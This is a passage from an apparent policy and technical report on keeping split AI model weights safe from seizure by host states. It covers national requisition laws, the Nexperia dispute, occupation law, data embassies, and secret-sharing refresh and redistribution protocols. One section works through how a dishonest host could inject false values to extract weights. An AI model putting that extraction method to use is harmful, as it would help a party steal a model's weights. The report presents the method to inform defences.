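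That list does not include data, but during a mobilisation the state may also take control of telecommunications and information networks. In peacetime, the Data Security Law of 2021 obliges organisations to cooperate when the police or state-security bodies request data for national security or a criminal investigation. The Chinese authorities would therefore need the mobilisation law to requisition a host's machine, but could obtain its share of the weights under the Data Security Law.

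Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the broadest of the five on paper. In an emergency, which may be a war, a terrorist threat or a serious disruption of communications, ministers can make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. The Act expressly mentions the requisition or confiscation of property "with or without compensation". The regulations could also require people to perform specified functions, so they could apply to the engineers as well as to the server and its share of the weights.

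The government can use this power only if existing law is inadequate for the emergency, and the measures must be proportionate to it. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

| Power | Trigger | Equipment and services | Data |
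|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act, Title I | President finds a contract necessary for defence | Materials and services, at a price | Some technical information; weights unsettled |
| US IEEPA, clause (C) | Armed hostilities or a foreign attack | Property of foreigners involved in them | Probably, as intangible property |
| Dutch Goods Availability Act | Minister finds an order necessary to prepare for emergencies | Goods must stay available | Probably, since the bill included intangible things |
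| Chinese National Defense Mobilization Law | Formal mobilisation | Facilities, equipment, premises, materials | Not named, but other laws reach it |
| British Civil Contingencies Act | Emergency that existing law cannot handle | Any property; duties for people | Yes, if ministers so provide |

### How the Netherlands took control of Nexperia

An owner can face such measures even in a state that is neither hostile nor authoritarian. In 2025 the Dutch government used its Act against Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Nexperia has its headquarters in Nijmegen and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech.

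On 30 September 2025, Dutch Economic Affairs Minister Vincent Karremans used the Goods Availability Act to order Nexperia to make no changes to its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year (Taylor Wessing, 2025). He could also block or reverse the company's decisions, while normal production continued (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). No minister had used the Act since it came into force in 1952.

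Karremans said that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had improperly moved production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned. According to DutchNews' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025), which draws on court papers, American officials had warned the Dutch in June that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if Zhang stayed. But in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), Karremans told parliament that he had acted without instructions from any other country. He kept the order confidential until others made it public on 12 October.

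Separately, members of Nexperia's board went to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes over how companies are run. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote and put nearly all of the company's stock under a trustee. According to Just Auto, Wingtech complained that the judges had decided within a day and without hearing its arguments.

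China retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. About 70 per cent of the company's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda and other carmakers had to halt some production. Beijing relented after President Trump met Xi Jinping in late October. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and explained why in the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

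Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. A correction to *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025) clarified that the court's measures stayed in force. In December, Nexperia's Chinese unit told customers that it could operate on its own throughout 2026, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. Wingtech meanwhile threatened to claim up to 8 billion dollars from the Dutch state. In February 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation into Nexperia.

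The dispute then spread to Chinese courts. In May, Wingtech sued Nexperia entities and managers for 8 billion yuan, about 1.2 billion dollars, and in August a court in Dongguan froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan. On 2 November the same court barred the defendants from selling or transferring stock, assets or intellectual property, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026). Nexperia announced a lawsuit against Wingtech the next day. Wingtech put that claim at 2 billion dollars, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

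The Enterprise Chamber went further on 11 November 2026 by allowing the officials appointed by the court to look for investors who would take a minority or majority stake in Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech must let them do so and must withdraw two claims in Dongguan within seven days, or face fines of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech accuses the officials of planning an expropriation, but they deny this and say that nobody has decided to reduce its ownership. Wingtech intends to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

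Almost fourteen months after the first order, Wingtech still owned Nexperia but could not run it. This kind of trusteeship falls between compelled operation and nationalisation, and it has European precedents. After the invasion of Ukraine, Germany took control of two subsidiaries of Russia's Rosneft, and Germany and Poland took over companies linked to Gazprom (ClickOrlando, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). Trusteeship of Gazprom's former German subsidiary led to nationalisation within months.

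### How taking a server would differ

The Dutch minister wanted to keep factories and knowledge in Europe, so he took control of the company's decisions but did not seize its machines. A state that wants a share of a model's weights only has to copy a file, which fits on a memory stick if the model has 7 billion weights. Wingtech can recover its voting rights if it wins all its lawsuits, but no court could ensure that a government had deleted every copy of a share.

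Karremans's order remained secret for twelve days. If a host state imposed a similar secret order on a server operator, the other hosts could keep exchanging messages with that server without knowing that a minister could overrule its managers. An owner could require every host to sign a regular statement that it has received no government orders, and treat a missing statement as a warning. This would work only where the law does not compel the host to sign falsely.

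The Dutch measures also worked poorly outside the Netherlands. Dutch officials controlled the parent company, but the plant in Dongguan ignored the parent's instructions and built its own supply chain. Suppose one company runs hosts in three states and one of them takes over its head office. The new managers could order the foreign subsidiaries to send in their shares of the weights. If the subsidiaries disobey, as Nexperia's Chinese unit did, the weights stay secret, but the hosts may stop working together.

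A second government may also retaliate. Karremans told the Tweede Kamer that he had designed his order not to disrupt normal production and exports, but carmakers ran short of chips because China retaliated. The owner of a split model could similarly lose one host to a takeover and another to the retaliation. With five hosts and t = 1, the owner would still have the three needed for plain inference but could not lose another.

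### What an occupying army may take

If a foreign army occupies the host state, the law of occupation adds limits on taking property. The basic rules are in the regulations attached to the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907, which bind all states as customary law. They apply once territory is actually under the hostile army's authority.

Article 46 requires the occupier to respect private property and forbids confiscating it. Article 52 permits requisitions of goods and services from inhabitants, but only for the needs of the occupying army and in proportion to the country's resources. The local commander must authorise them, and the army must pay in cash or give a receipt and pay as soon as possible. The army may not make inhabitants take part in military operations against their own country. So an occupier could perhaps require a host's engineers to keep a translation service running for its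 troops, but not to help it select targets.

Under Article 53, an occupying army may take any movable property of the occupied state that is useful for military operations, without compensation. It may also seize privately owned munitions and equipment for transport or for "the transmission of news", but must return them and settle compensation when peace is made.

A router or telephone exchange clearly transmits news in this sense, but a server that multiplies masked numbers for an AI model might not, even though it communicates constantly. If it does not, the occupier has to rely on Article 52 and show that its army in the territory needs the machine. In 1956 a Singapore court ruled that Japan had broken these rules when it took oil from private companies in the Dutch East Indies to supply its wider war effort. An occupier that shipped a host's disks home to advance its own AI industry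 would have the same difficulty.

A server's protection also depends on who hosts it. A ministry's server is state property, so it has less protection than a company's. A state university's server has more protection than a ministry's because Article 56 treats the property of educational and scientific institutions as private even when the state owns it.

These articles assume that taking property deprives its owner of it, as taking a truck does, but a file can be copied without the owner losing it. If soldiers copy a share and leave the server running, the occupier can argue that it has confiscated nothing, since the owner still has everything it had before. The duty to return seized property at the end of the war is also hard to apply, because handing back a copy does not make the share secret again.

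The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts did not regard data as property for these purposes, though a minority disagreed. The owner could also point out that Article 46 requires the occupier to respect private property, which is a broader duty than not confiscating it, and that many legal systems protect trade secrets. On either view, the 1907 rules protect the server more securely than the share of the weights stored on it.

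### Internet providers in occupied Kherson

Russian troops occupied the Ukrainian city of Kherson in early March 2022. At first, local internet providers kept using Ukrainian networks, but on 30 April most of the region lost its connection. When service returned, traffic from the local provider Khersontelecom went through Miranda Media, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and from there to Russia's Rostelecom. The provider returned to Ukrainian routes within days, but after another outage at the end of May, more of the region's traffic moved to Russian networks.

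The occupiers needed the providers' equipment and the people who knew how to run it. The owner of one provider told *The New York Times* that Russians had held guns to technicians' heads. By the definitions above, this was compelled operation. It also let Russia monitor and censor traffic, which is hard to justify under Article 52 as a need of the occupying army. After Ukraine recaptured the city in November 2022, providers there reconnected to Ukrainian networks.

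An AI host in Kherson might have stayed online through most of this. Its messages would have carried the right digital signatures, since its usual staff would still have been running the same machine. Encryption would have prevented Miranda Media, the Russian network, from reading the messages, but the company could have delayed or blocked them. Soldiers in the building could also have copied the disk.

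However, companies that monitor the internet could see from abroad that Kherson's traffic had shifted to Russia, because networks announce to one another which paths lead to them. An owner could monitor the routes to its hosts in the same way and treat an unexplained change as a possible capture. This warning would come sooner than most other evidence, though it would not prove that anyone had touched the share. The other hosts could then stop sending messages to the affected server, if enough of them remained to continue.

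### Data embassies

Some states try to rule out seizure by treaty. A data embassy is a set of servers on foreign soil that a treaty protects from the host state's jurisdiction. Estonia created the first in Luxembourg, and Monaco also has one there. An ordinary backup abroad is still subject to the host country's courts and warrants, as Daniel Nieto of the research firm Gartner explains in ITPro's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion*.

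Under the agreement that Estonia and Luxembourg signed in 2017, the premises are inviolable and exempt from search, requisition, attachment (a court's seizure of property to satisfy a claim) and execution. Luxembourg's officials may enter only with Estonia's consent. Agnes Kasper, head of the law branch at NATO's cyber defence centre, says in ITPro that the two governments wrote these terms down because the Vienna Conventions on diplomatic and consular relations predate cloud computing and do not directly address such an arrangement.

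Estonia supplements the treaty with technical safeguards. Its ministries encrypt their backups before sending them, nobody can alter or delete the stored copies, and each ministry must test once a year that it can restore its data. Nieto describes a common design in which the keys stay in the home country, so the host nation has only hardware holding data it cannot decrypt. Estonia also has a live government cloud in Luxembourg, which can take over services if the systems at home fail.

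Gulf states have proposed to offer data embassies on a larger scale. A Saudi draft law of 2025 would permit several kinds. These range from data centres over which the guest country would have full autonomy to centres under a mixed legal regime, in which Saudi courts could assist foreign courts, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). Saudi Arabia had not enacted the law by January 2026.

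That month G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced its own "Digital Embassies". Governments would agree on whose law applies to the data and systems, and a G42 subsidiary would control access, security and audits, according to G42 (2026). The company promises governments "full legal authority and control" wherever the servers are. A government that accepts would still depend on the host state to honour the agreement and on a local company to operate the controls.

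#### What immunity can achieve

A treaty of this kind addresses the most ordinary ways a server might be taken, such as through a search warrant, a creditor's claim or a minister's requisition order. Host-state officials who receive such an order would have a legal reason to refuse it, and the operator could rely on the treaty as well as its contract in court. Breaking the treaty would also damage the state's reputation as a host, which matters to a country like Luxembourg that wants other governments as customers.

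Treaty immunity would complement secret sharing by making the loss of a server less likely, which secret sharing cannot do. If a host state breaks the treaty and seizes a running server that holds just one share of the weights, it still obtains only that share. Encryption with a key kept in the home state, by contrast, protects only a stored backup.

#### Whether immunity covers a private company's weights

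Estonia's agreement protects the data and systems of the Estonian state, so an AI company with servers in Luxembourg gets no immunity from it. G42 also makes its offer to governments, and ITPro concludes that private businesses would find the arrangement much harder to copy because they cannot sign treaties.

Host states could extend similar protection to companies by statute. A 2018 decree in Bahrain allows data that foreign cloud customers store in the country to be subject to the law of their home state. The Saudi draft contains a comparable category for customers of commercial providers. But a statute is weaker than a treaty because the host state's legislature can repeal it without breaking a promise to another government.

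The home state could also extend its immunity to the servers, for instance by controlling them itself in data embassies abroad. Five such sites might be safe from seizure by their host states, but the home state would then have legal authority over all of them. The EDPB's conditions for split processing exclude this arrangement, though an owner that trusts its home state may accept it.

#### War between the parties

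Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations expressly requires the host state to respect and protect an ordinary embassy's premises, property and archives even in an armed conflict. A data embassy has that protection only if its treaty provides for it or a court accepts that the servers belong to the diplomatic mission.

War does not automatically end a treaty. The UN's International Law Commission said so in its 2011 draft articles and listed treaties on diplomatic relations among those likely to continue. An agreement on inviolable servers resembles such a treaty, but it also resembles a contract to rent data-centre space, which an enemy would hardly expect to continue. The parties could remove most of the doubt with a clause that keeps the immunity in force during an armed conflict.

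Even a clear rule may fail to protect secrets. After militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice ruled that Iran had violated its obligations. Meanwhile, the occupiers pieced together shredded American documents, and Iran published them.

#### A third state that occupies the site

If another country invaded Luxembourg, Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg would not bind the invader, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. The invader would still have to obey the Hague Regulations and the customary rules on diplomatic property. But Kasper's explanation of why Estonia needed a separate agreement suggests that those customary rules may not cover a data embassy.

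When Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, it ordered foreign embassies there to close, and its soldiers later entered several diplomatic premises. The UN Security Council demanded that Iraq withdraw the order and condemned the raids. Iraq's obligations towards those embassies were much clearer than any invader's obligations towards a data embassy would be.

Another weakness of the Gulf proposals is that immunity from requisition gives an owner some protection against official orders but none against enemy attack. Drones struck Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain six weeks after G42 announced its offer, and Bahrain's decree on foreign data did not help customers who lost their data.

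## What a seized share is worth and how it is replaced

A government that seizes a host's server obtains one share of the weights, which by itself reveals nothing about them. The share still has some value, because if t = 2, the government now needs only two more to reconstruct the model, instead of three. The remaining hosts can cancel this advantage by replacing all their shares with new ones that cannot be combined with the captured one. They also have to replace the missing server, and until they do, the government may be able to keep the whole service offline.

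### What officials obtain with the server

#### A powered-off disk

If the disk is unencrypted, officials can read the share, the program that runs the model and the host's records. The program describes the model's architecture, and the size of the share reveals the number of weights. Logs may show when customers sent questions, from which internet addresses, and roughly how long the questions were.

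A rival developer would gain little from the architecture. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) notes that language model architectures are largely standardised and often public, and that the learned weights are the provider's core intellectual property. An intelligence service might be more interested in the traffic logs, especially if the customers include foreign ministries or banks.

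The disk may also hold the private key the host uses to sign its messages. When Ukrainian authorities seized two servers belonging to the VPN provider Windscribe (2021), the disks were unencrypted and contained a private key. Windscribe said the authorities could use the key to impersonate one of its servers only under several conditions, including control over the victim's network. With a split model, someone who has a host's key could try to take that host's place when the group next hands out shares. The other hosts should therefore stop accepting the key as soon as they learn of the seizure.

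The hosts should also discard or replace their stored random material, which includes each host's share of the random number a that masks a weight during multiplication. Someone who collects t + 1 of those shares can work out a and add it to the difference the hosts revealed, which is the weight minus a. This gives them the weight, even if the hosts have since replaced their shares of it.

#### A running server whose staff obey the state

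A state that controls the staff can read everything on the disk and in memory, and it receives every new share the group sends to the host. It can also make the server send false numbers. Zhang and colleagues call it standard in private inference to assume that servers follow the protocol. *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) describes a three-server system that is guaranteed to hide the weights and the user's text only as long as all parties follow the protocol.

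The earlier multiplication example shows how a false number can expose a weight. The hosts multiply the weight 7 by the input 3, using a = 2, b = 5 and c = 10, and reveal the masked differences 5 and 9. Suppose one host adds 1 to its part of the second difference, so that the group calculates with 10 instead of 9. The result is then

10 + 5 × 5 + 10 × 2 + 5 × 10 = 105

which is 6 modulo 11, while the correct result is 10. The error is 6 − 10 = −4, or 7 modulo 11, which is exactly the hidden weight.

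The state needs an accomplice among the customers to see the error, someone who asks the same question twice and compares the answers. A dishonest host can disturb the calculation in any layer, while an ordinary customer can choose only the text that enters the first. The last layer is the easiest target because its results go straight to the customer. If the service returns a numerical score for every possible next token, one falsified query reveals a column of the last weight matrix. A model with 4,096 internal values per token has 4,096 such columns, so a few thousand queries would reveal that matrix without a second share. The effects of errors in earlier layers mix with one another and are harder to interpret.

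*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* defends a similar assumption for its own system by arguing that cloud providers have financial and reputational reasons to follow the protocol. Those reasons matter less once a government threatens the provider's staff with prison. An owner who expects such threats needs a protocol with authentication tags, which would detect the false number and stop the computation.

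#### A server that officials copy and return

In February 2026, Dutch authorities took a Windscribe server from its rack. According to the company, the authorities had no warrant and said they would return the server after fully analysing it (TechRadar, *Dutch authorities seized one of Windscribe VPN's servers*, 2026).

Officials could copy the share on a host's seized server and then return the machine. They might also alter its software or chips to read new shares as they arrive. The operator cannot easily rule this out by inspection, so the safest course is to treat the returned machine as lost and use new hardware.

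The table shows what each capture means for five hosts with t = 2. Share refresh, which replaces all the shares, makes the first and third captures worthless.

| What the state has | Further shares needed now | Further shares needed after a refresh | Power over the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unencrypted disk, powered off | 2 | 3 | The host is offline until the group replaces it |
| A running server with obedient staff | 2 | 2, as long as the host stays in the group | It can stop the host or send false numbers at any time |
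| A copy of a server it has returned | 2 | 3, or 2 if it left hidden software | None, unless it left hidden software |

The power to stop the service may be worth more to a state than the share itself. With five hosts and t = 2, a single host state can switch the model off, and it could demand free access for its own agencies or the removal of a sanction before switching it back on. China gained comparable leverage over carmakers when it blocked exports from Nexperia's factory. The host state's leverage lasts only until a substitute host is running.

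### How hosts refresh their shares

In share refresh, the hosts add a fresh sharing of zero to their existing shares. Every host's share changes, but the weights stay the same because only zero has been added to them. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) sets out the procedure for Shamir shares.

The weight 7 from the earlier example lies on the line P(x) = 7 + 3x, modulo 11, and the three hosts hold 10, 2 and 5. To refresh them, the hosts take these steps:

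1. Each host secretly draws a random line through zero. Host 1 draws the slope 2, host 2 draws 5 and host 3 draws 8.
2. Each host calculates its line's value at the other hosts' points and sends each of them the value for its point. Host 1 sends 4 to host 2 and 6 to host 3, and keeps 2 for itself.
3. Each host adds the three values it now has to its old share.
4. Each host deletes the old share and all the values it used.

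| | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Value from host 1's line | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Value from host 2's line | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Value from host 3's line | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| New share (sum, modulo 11) | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 7x, which still starts at the weight, 7. Suppose a government copied host 1's old share, 10, and now captures host 2's new share, also 10. From the old share it learns that the weight plus the old slope is 10, and from the new share that the weight plus twice the new slope is 10. Every weight from 0 to 10 satisfies both equations for some pair of slopes, so the government still knows nothing about the weight. With two shares of the same generation, meaning from the same refresh, it could have calculated the weight.

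Regular refreshes therefore shorten the time an attacker has to break into enough servers. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret with a five-year lifetime, where a weekly refresh cuts the attacker's time from five years to one week.

#### Hosts that cheat during a refresh

A hostile host could damage the model by using a line that does not pass through zero. If host 1 used 1 + 2x, the weight would change from 7 to 8, and nobody would notice until the model gave wrong answers. The 1995 protocol prevents this by making each host publish a commitment, a number that fixes its choice of slope without revealing it.

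In a small version of the check, the hosts calculate commitments modulo 23. Host 1 publishes 2 raised to the slope of its line, which is 2² = 4. Host 3 has received the value 6, so it calculates 2⁶ = 64, which is 18 modulo 23. It also raises the published 4 to the power of its own position, 3, and gets 64 again. The results match, so the line passes through zero. If host 1 had used the line 1 + 2x, host 3 would have received 7, and 2⁷ is 13 modulo 23, which doesn't match 18.

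If a host complains that it received a wrong value, the sender can publish that value and prove that it is the one it encrypted and sent. The other hosts then know which of the two lied, and if it was the sender, they leave its line out of the sum.

With numbers this small, anyone can find the slope by trial and error. Even the 8-byte numbers that inference systems often use are too short to protect a commitment of this kind, and separate commitments for each of a trillion weights would take up a lot of space. Hosts that refresh a whole model would probably check random combinations of many lines at once. Published schemes for verifiable refresh can also contain mistakes. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel found attacks on existing ones and proposed corrections.

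#### Conditions for a successful refresh

A refresh keeps the weights secret only if no attacker obtains more than t shares of any one generation. Once a government has t + 1 shares of the same generation, it can reconstruct the weights, and later refreshes do not help. A host that an attacker controls during a refresh counts towards the limit in both generations, because the attacker sees its old share and its new one.

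Herzberg and colleagues also require that fewer than half of the hosts be corrupt or crashed in any period. Their protocol assumes that messages arrive on time, which is doubtful between continents. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a refresh protocol that tolerates delayed messages. *Brief Announcement*, by Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2016), addresses refresh in groups where a majority of hosts may be dishonest.

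The hosts must delete their old shares. If host 2 keeps a backup from last year, a government that captured host 1 last year can seize the backup and combine the two shares. Cloud companies copy disks automatically, and a host state may order a company to preserve its files. No test can prove to the owner that a host has deleted every copy, so the owner has to trust most of its hosts to do so. With t = 2, one host that keeps its old shares does limited damage, because an attacker still needs two other shares of the same generation.

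The 1995 protocol also renews the hosts' signing keys. Each host creates a new key for the next period and signs the announcement with its old key. If a thief with the old key announces a different new key, the other hosts see two conflicting announcements with valid signatures and know that someone has stolen the key. They can detect the theft this way only if the real host can still send its announcement. If officials have carried the server away, the other hosts receive only the thief's announcement, which looks genuine.

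Herzberg and colleagues assume that the system's managers can expel an intruder by rebooting the server. This works against a hacker who has installed malicious software. If a ministry controls the building, a reboot doesn't end that control, and the owner has to move the host's role to another state.

### How the remaining hosts bring in a replacement

#### Rebuilding a lost share

If a disk burns and nobody has obtained its contents, the other hosts can rebuild the same share on a new machine. They must do this without sending the new machine their own shares, which it could use to calculate the weight.

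Suppose host 3 loses its new share, 6, while hosts 1 and 2 still have 3 and 10. Hosts 1 and 2 together generate a random line that is zero at host 3's position. This line might add 10 to host 1's share and 5 to host 2's. Host 1 then sends 3 + 10 = 13, or 2 modulo 11, and host 2 sends 10 + 5 = 15, or 4. Host 3 draws a line through these two values and recovers its share, 6, from the line's value at its own position. It cannot calculate the weight, because the random line has changed the starting value.

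After a seizure, this procedure would give the substitute host the same share that the government already has, so the hosts would also have to refresh all the shares.

#### Moving the shares to a different group

Redistribution lets the owner permanently remove a host, add others and, if needed, change the threshold. *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems* (Wong, Wang and Wing, 2002) describes a version in which the new hosts can check what they receive. It builds on an earlier protocol by Yvo Desmedt and Sushil Jajodia.

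Suppose a government seizes host 3, and the owner wants to replace it with a new host 4 in another state. Host 1 holds the share 3, and host 2 holds the share 10. Each splits its own share among the new group as if it were a secret, instead of combining it with the other's. Host 1 uses the random line 3 + 4x, and host 2 uses 10 + 2x.

| | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of host 1's share | 7 | 0 | 8 |
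| Piece of host 2's share | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| New share: twice the first piece minus the second | 2 | 8 | 9 |

Each host combines its two pieces using the rule that would recover the weight from the two old shares, 3 and 10. For those shares, the rule gives 2 × 3 − 10 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The hosts' results, 2, 8 and 9, are new shares on the line 7 + 6x modulo 11. Combining the seized share, 6, with any one of them does not recover the weight. No machine has held the weight at any point.

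To raise the privacy threshold to t′ = 2, hosts 1 and 2 would split their shares with random parabolas instead of lines, and the new group would have to be larger. Wong and colleagues prove that t old shares and t′ new ones together do not determine the secret, where t and t′ are the old and new thresholds. But t + 1 old shares still do, so raising the threshold adds no protection if the old hosts keep their shares.

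Redistribution needs at least t + 1 honest old hosts. With five hosts and t = 2, the group can replace two hosts that disappear at the same time, but if three disappear, nobody can rebuild the model from the remaining two. An owner who has just lost one host should start the redistribution before another leaves.

A dishonest old host can sabotage the transfer by splitting the wrong number. If host 1 split 4 instead of its share, 3, the pieces would all be consistent with one another, but the weight would become 2 × 4 − 10 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11. Wong and colleagues found that earlier protocols missed this kind of fraud. In their version, each old host also keeps a commitment to the original secret, and the new hosts check the result against it.

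The check shows that somebody cheated but not who, because the new hosts know the commitment only from the old ones. The new hosts may have to start again with a different selection of old hosts until the check passes. If two of five old hosts are hostile and three must take part, this could take up to nine restarts.

### Why additive shares need a master copy

Hosts with additive shares can refresh them by adding random numbers that sum to zero, if every host is present. But they cannot rebuild a missing share as they could with Shamir shares, because the surviving shares contain no information about it.

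The owner therefore needs a master copy, a complete set of the weights kept somewhere else. To replace the lost piece, it subtracts the surviving pieces from the weight. If the weight 7 consists of the pieces 4, 9 and 5, as before, and the 5 is lost, the owner calculates 7 − 4 − 9 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. The hosts would have to send the owner the surviving pieces, unless it had kept the short random seeds from which it generated them.

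A master copy undoes much of the benefit of splitting the model, because a government that seizes it needs no share from any other state. Wong and colleagues reject a central recovery server for the same reason, since an attacker who compromises it sees every secret. If the copy is in the owner's home state, that state's courts can order the owner to hand it over, and a spy has to break into only one building.

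A developer that trained the model on its own machines starts with a complete copy at home. If it keeps a copy there, splitting the weights protects the model from the host states, but not from the home state or from thieves there. To protect the model from its home state too, the developer has to delete the original after distributing the shares and choose a scheme that can survive the loss of some shares.

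The owner can make the master copy safer by encrypting it, storing it offline and splitting the key among several states. Because the key is short, its holders can use Shamir's scheme and easily stand in for one another. But whenever the owner needs the copy, the complete weights will be readable on one machine, just after a host state has shown that it is willing to seize servers. The owner could instead store a second copy of each additive piece with a different host. This is a form of replicated sharing, which survives losses but allows a smaller group of hosts to reconstruct the weights.

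### How long a replacement takes

If each number takes 8 bytes, one additive share of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters is 8.4 terabytes:

1.05 × 10¹² × 8 bytes = 8.4 × 10¹² bytes

Over a connection of 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) per second, an owner with a master copy would need about 1.9 hours (6,720 seconds) to send the share to a new host. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the share is 22.4 terabytes and the transfer would take about 5 hours.

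Shamir shares are the same size, but a replacement host has to receive a full-length message from each of t + 1 hosts. In the table, t = 2 and every host has a 10-gigabit connection.

| Task | 1.05 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Send one additive share from a master copy | 1.9 hours | 5.0 hours |
| Replace one host with Shamir shares | 5.6 hours | 14.9 hours |
| Move all Shamir shares to five new hosts | 9.3 hours | 24.9 hours |

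In the last row, the old hosts' outgoing connections limit the speed, because each old host has to send a piece to all five new hosts. Nine failed attempts at this task would take about three and a half days for the smaller model.

These times are short compared with the weeks or months the owner could need to find a data centre in a suitable state, sign a contract, obtain any export licence and install graphics processors. A host state's bargaining power depends mostly on this longer delay, which an owner can shorten by keeping an empty standby host ready.

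#### Why a refresh needs much less data

If five hosts refreshed the smaller model as described above, each would send 8.4 terabytes to each of the other four, which would take about 7.5 hours. They can avoid nearly all of this traffic by sending seeds instead. A seed is a short random number, perhaps 32 bytes long. A standard algorithm expands it into a practically endless stream of numbers, and everyone who starts from the same seed gets the same stream.

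With t = 1, each host can send the others one seed, from which they generate the slopes for all the weights. This reveals nothing extra, because a line through zero has only one unknown, its slope, which a host can work out from the single value it receives. In the example above, host 1 received the value 5 from host 2, so it could already tell that host 2's slope was 5. With five hosts and t = 2, the group can use five seeds and withhold a different one from each host. The hosts still have to rewrite their disks, but they exchange only a few hundred bytes.

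The new host's share cannot come from a seed in this way. A refresh adds random numbers unrelated to the model, which the hosts can generate anywhere. A replacement share has to fit the existing shares, so it carries information that the new machine does not have. With additive shares, the owner could give the new host a seed to generate a random share, but would then have to send another host a full-length file of corrections to its own share, one for every weight.

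Anyone who has last week's share and finds this week's seeds can calculate the new share, so the hosts must delete the seeds as carefully as the old shares. Using seeds also makes the protection depend on the algorithm, whereas fresh random numbers would protect the weights even from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

### Erasing a share when someone seizes the server

A host can deny officials its share by keeping it only in memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Windscribe said that the server the Dutch authorities took worked this way, so they would find only a standard installation of the Ubuntu operating system. But John Scott-Railton, a researcher at Citizen Lab, wrote in a post quoted by TechRadar that equipment for seizing servers without cutting the power is commonplace. Officials with such equipment could take the server away while it was running and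 copy its memory later.

Few servers have 8.4 terabytes of memory. It is cheaper to encrypt the share on disk and keep only the key in memory. Someone who takes the disk without the key cannot read the share. To guard against a seizure while the server is powered on, the operator could add sensors that erase the key when someone opens the case, moves the machine or disconnects its network cable.

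Such sensors would also erase the key after harmless events, such as a technician opening the wrong cabinet, a small earthquake or an ordinary power failure. Suppose each of five hosts has one false alarm a year, and the group needs 5.6 hours to send a new share. With t = 2 and the plain protocol, every alarm would stop the service, leaving it offline for about 28 hours a year. With t = 1, the service would continue during each alarm, because three hosts are enough to run it.

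Several alarms at once are much more dangerous than one. If t = 2 and a regional power failure or a faulty software update erased the keys of three of the five hosts, only two shares would be left. Without a master copy, the model would be permanently lost, even though no government had tried to take it.

The owner can reduce this danger by giving the other hosts shares of each disk key. After a false alarm, they would check with the operator and return the key, and the host would be back online within minutes. After a real seizure, they would refuse. But they have to tell the two cases apart, and officials who are holding the operator's staff might persuade them that nothing is wrong. A waiting period and a site visit by someone from another state would make the deception harder but would lengthen the outage.

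Automatic erasure does not protect a share when the host's staff obey the state, because nobody opens the case or cuts the power to trigger it. It can also expose local staff to prosecution for destroying evidence. Erasure therefore suits a group that has spare hosts and expects police raids or looting, but it is a poor choice when losing one host stops the service. Ordinary disk encryption is still useful in that case, because someone outside the host state can restore the key after a power failure.

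### Unextractable Protocol Models

A different method gives up the strict secrecy of shares for speed. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposed models that many participants train and run together, and that nobody can extract without using more computing power than it takes to train them from scratch. The purpose was commercial, because participants could charge for access only if none of them could extract the model. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025) presented a working method in *Unextractable Protocol Models* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

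The method divides the model by layer, so each participant holds a block of real weights instead of a random-looking share. Neighbouring participants periodically change their weights in ways that cancel out. For example, if one participant multiplies its input by 4 and the next multiplies by 5, together they multiply by 20. When the first doubles its weight to 8 and the second halves its weight to 2.5, they still multiply by 20. Later they change the weights again, to 40 and 0.5. An attacker who copied the 8 before this second change and the 0.5 after it has a model that multiplies by 4 instead of 20.

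In a real model, the participants use random matrices with millions of entries instead of a factor of 2 or 5. They delete each matrix after applying it. As with share refresh, blocks from different times do not fit together.

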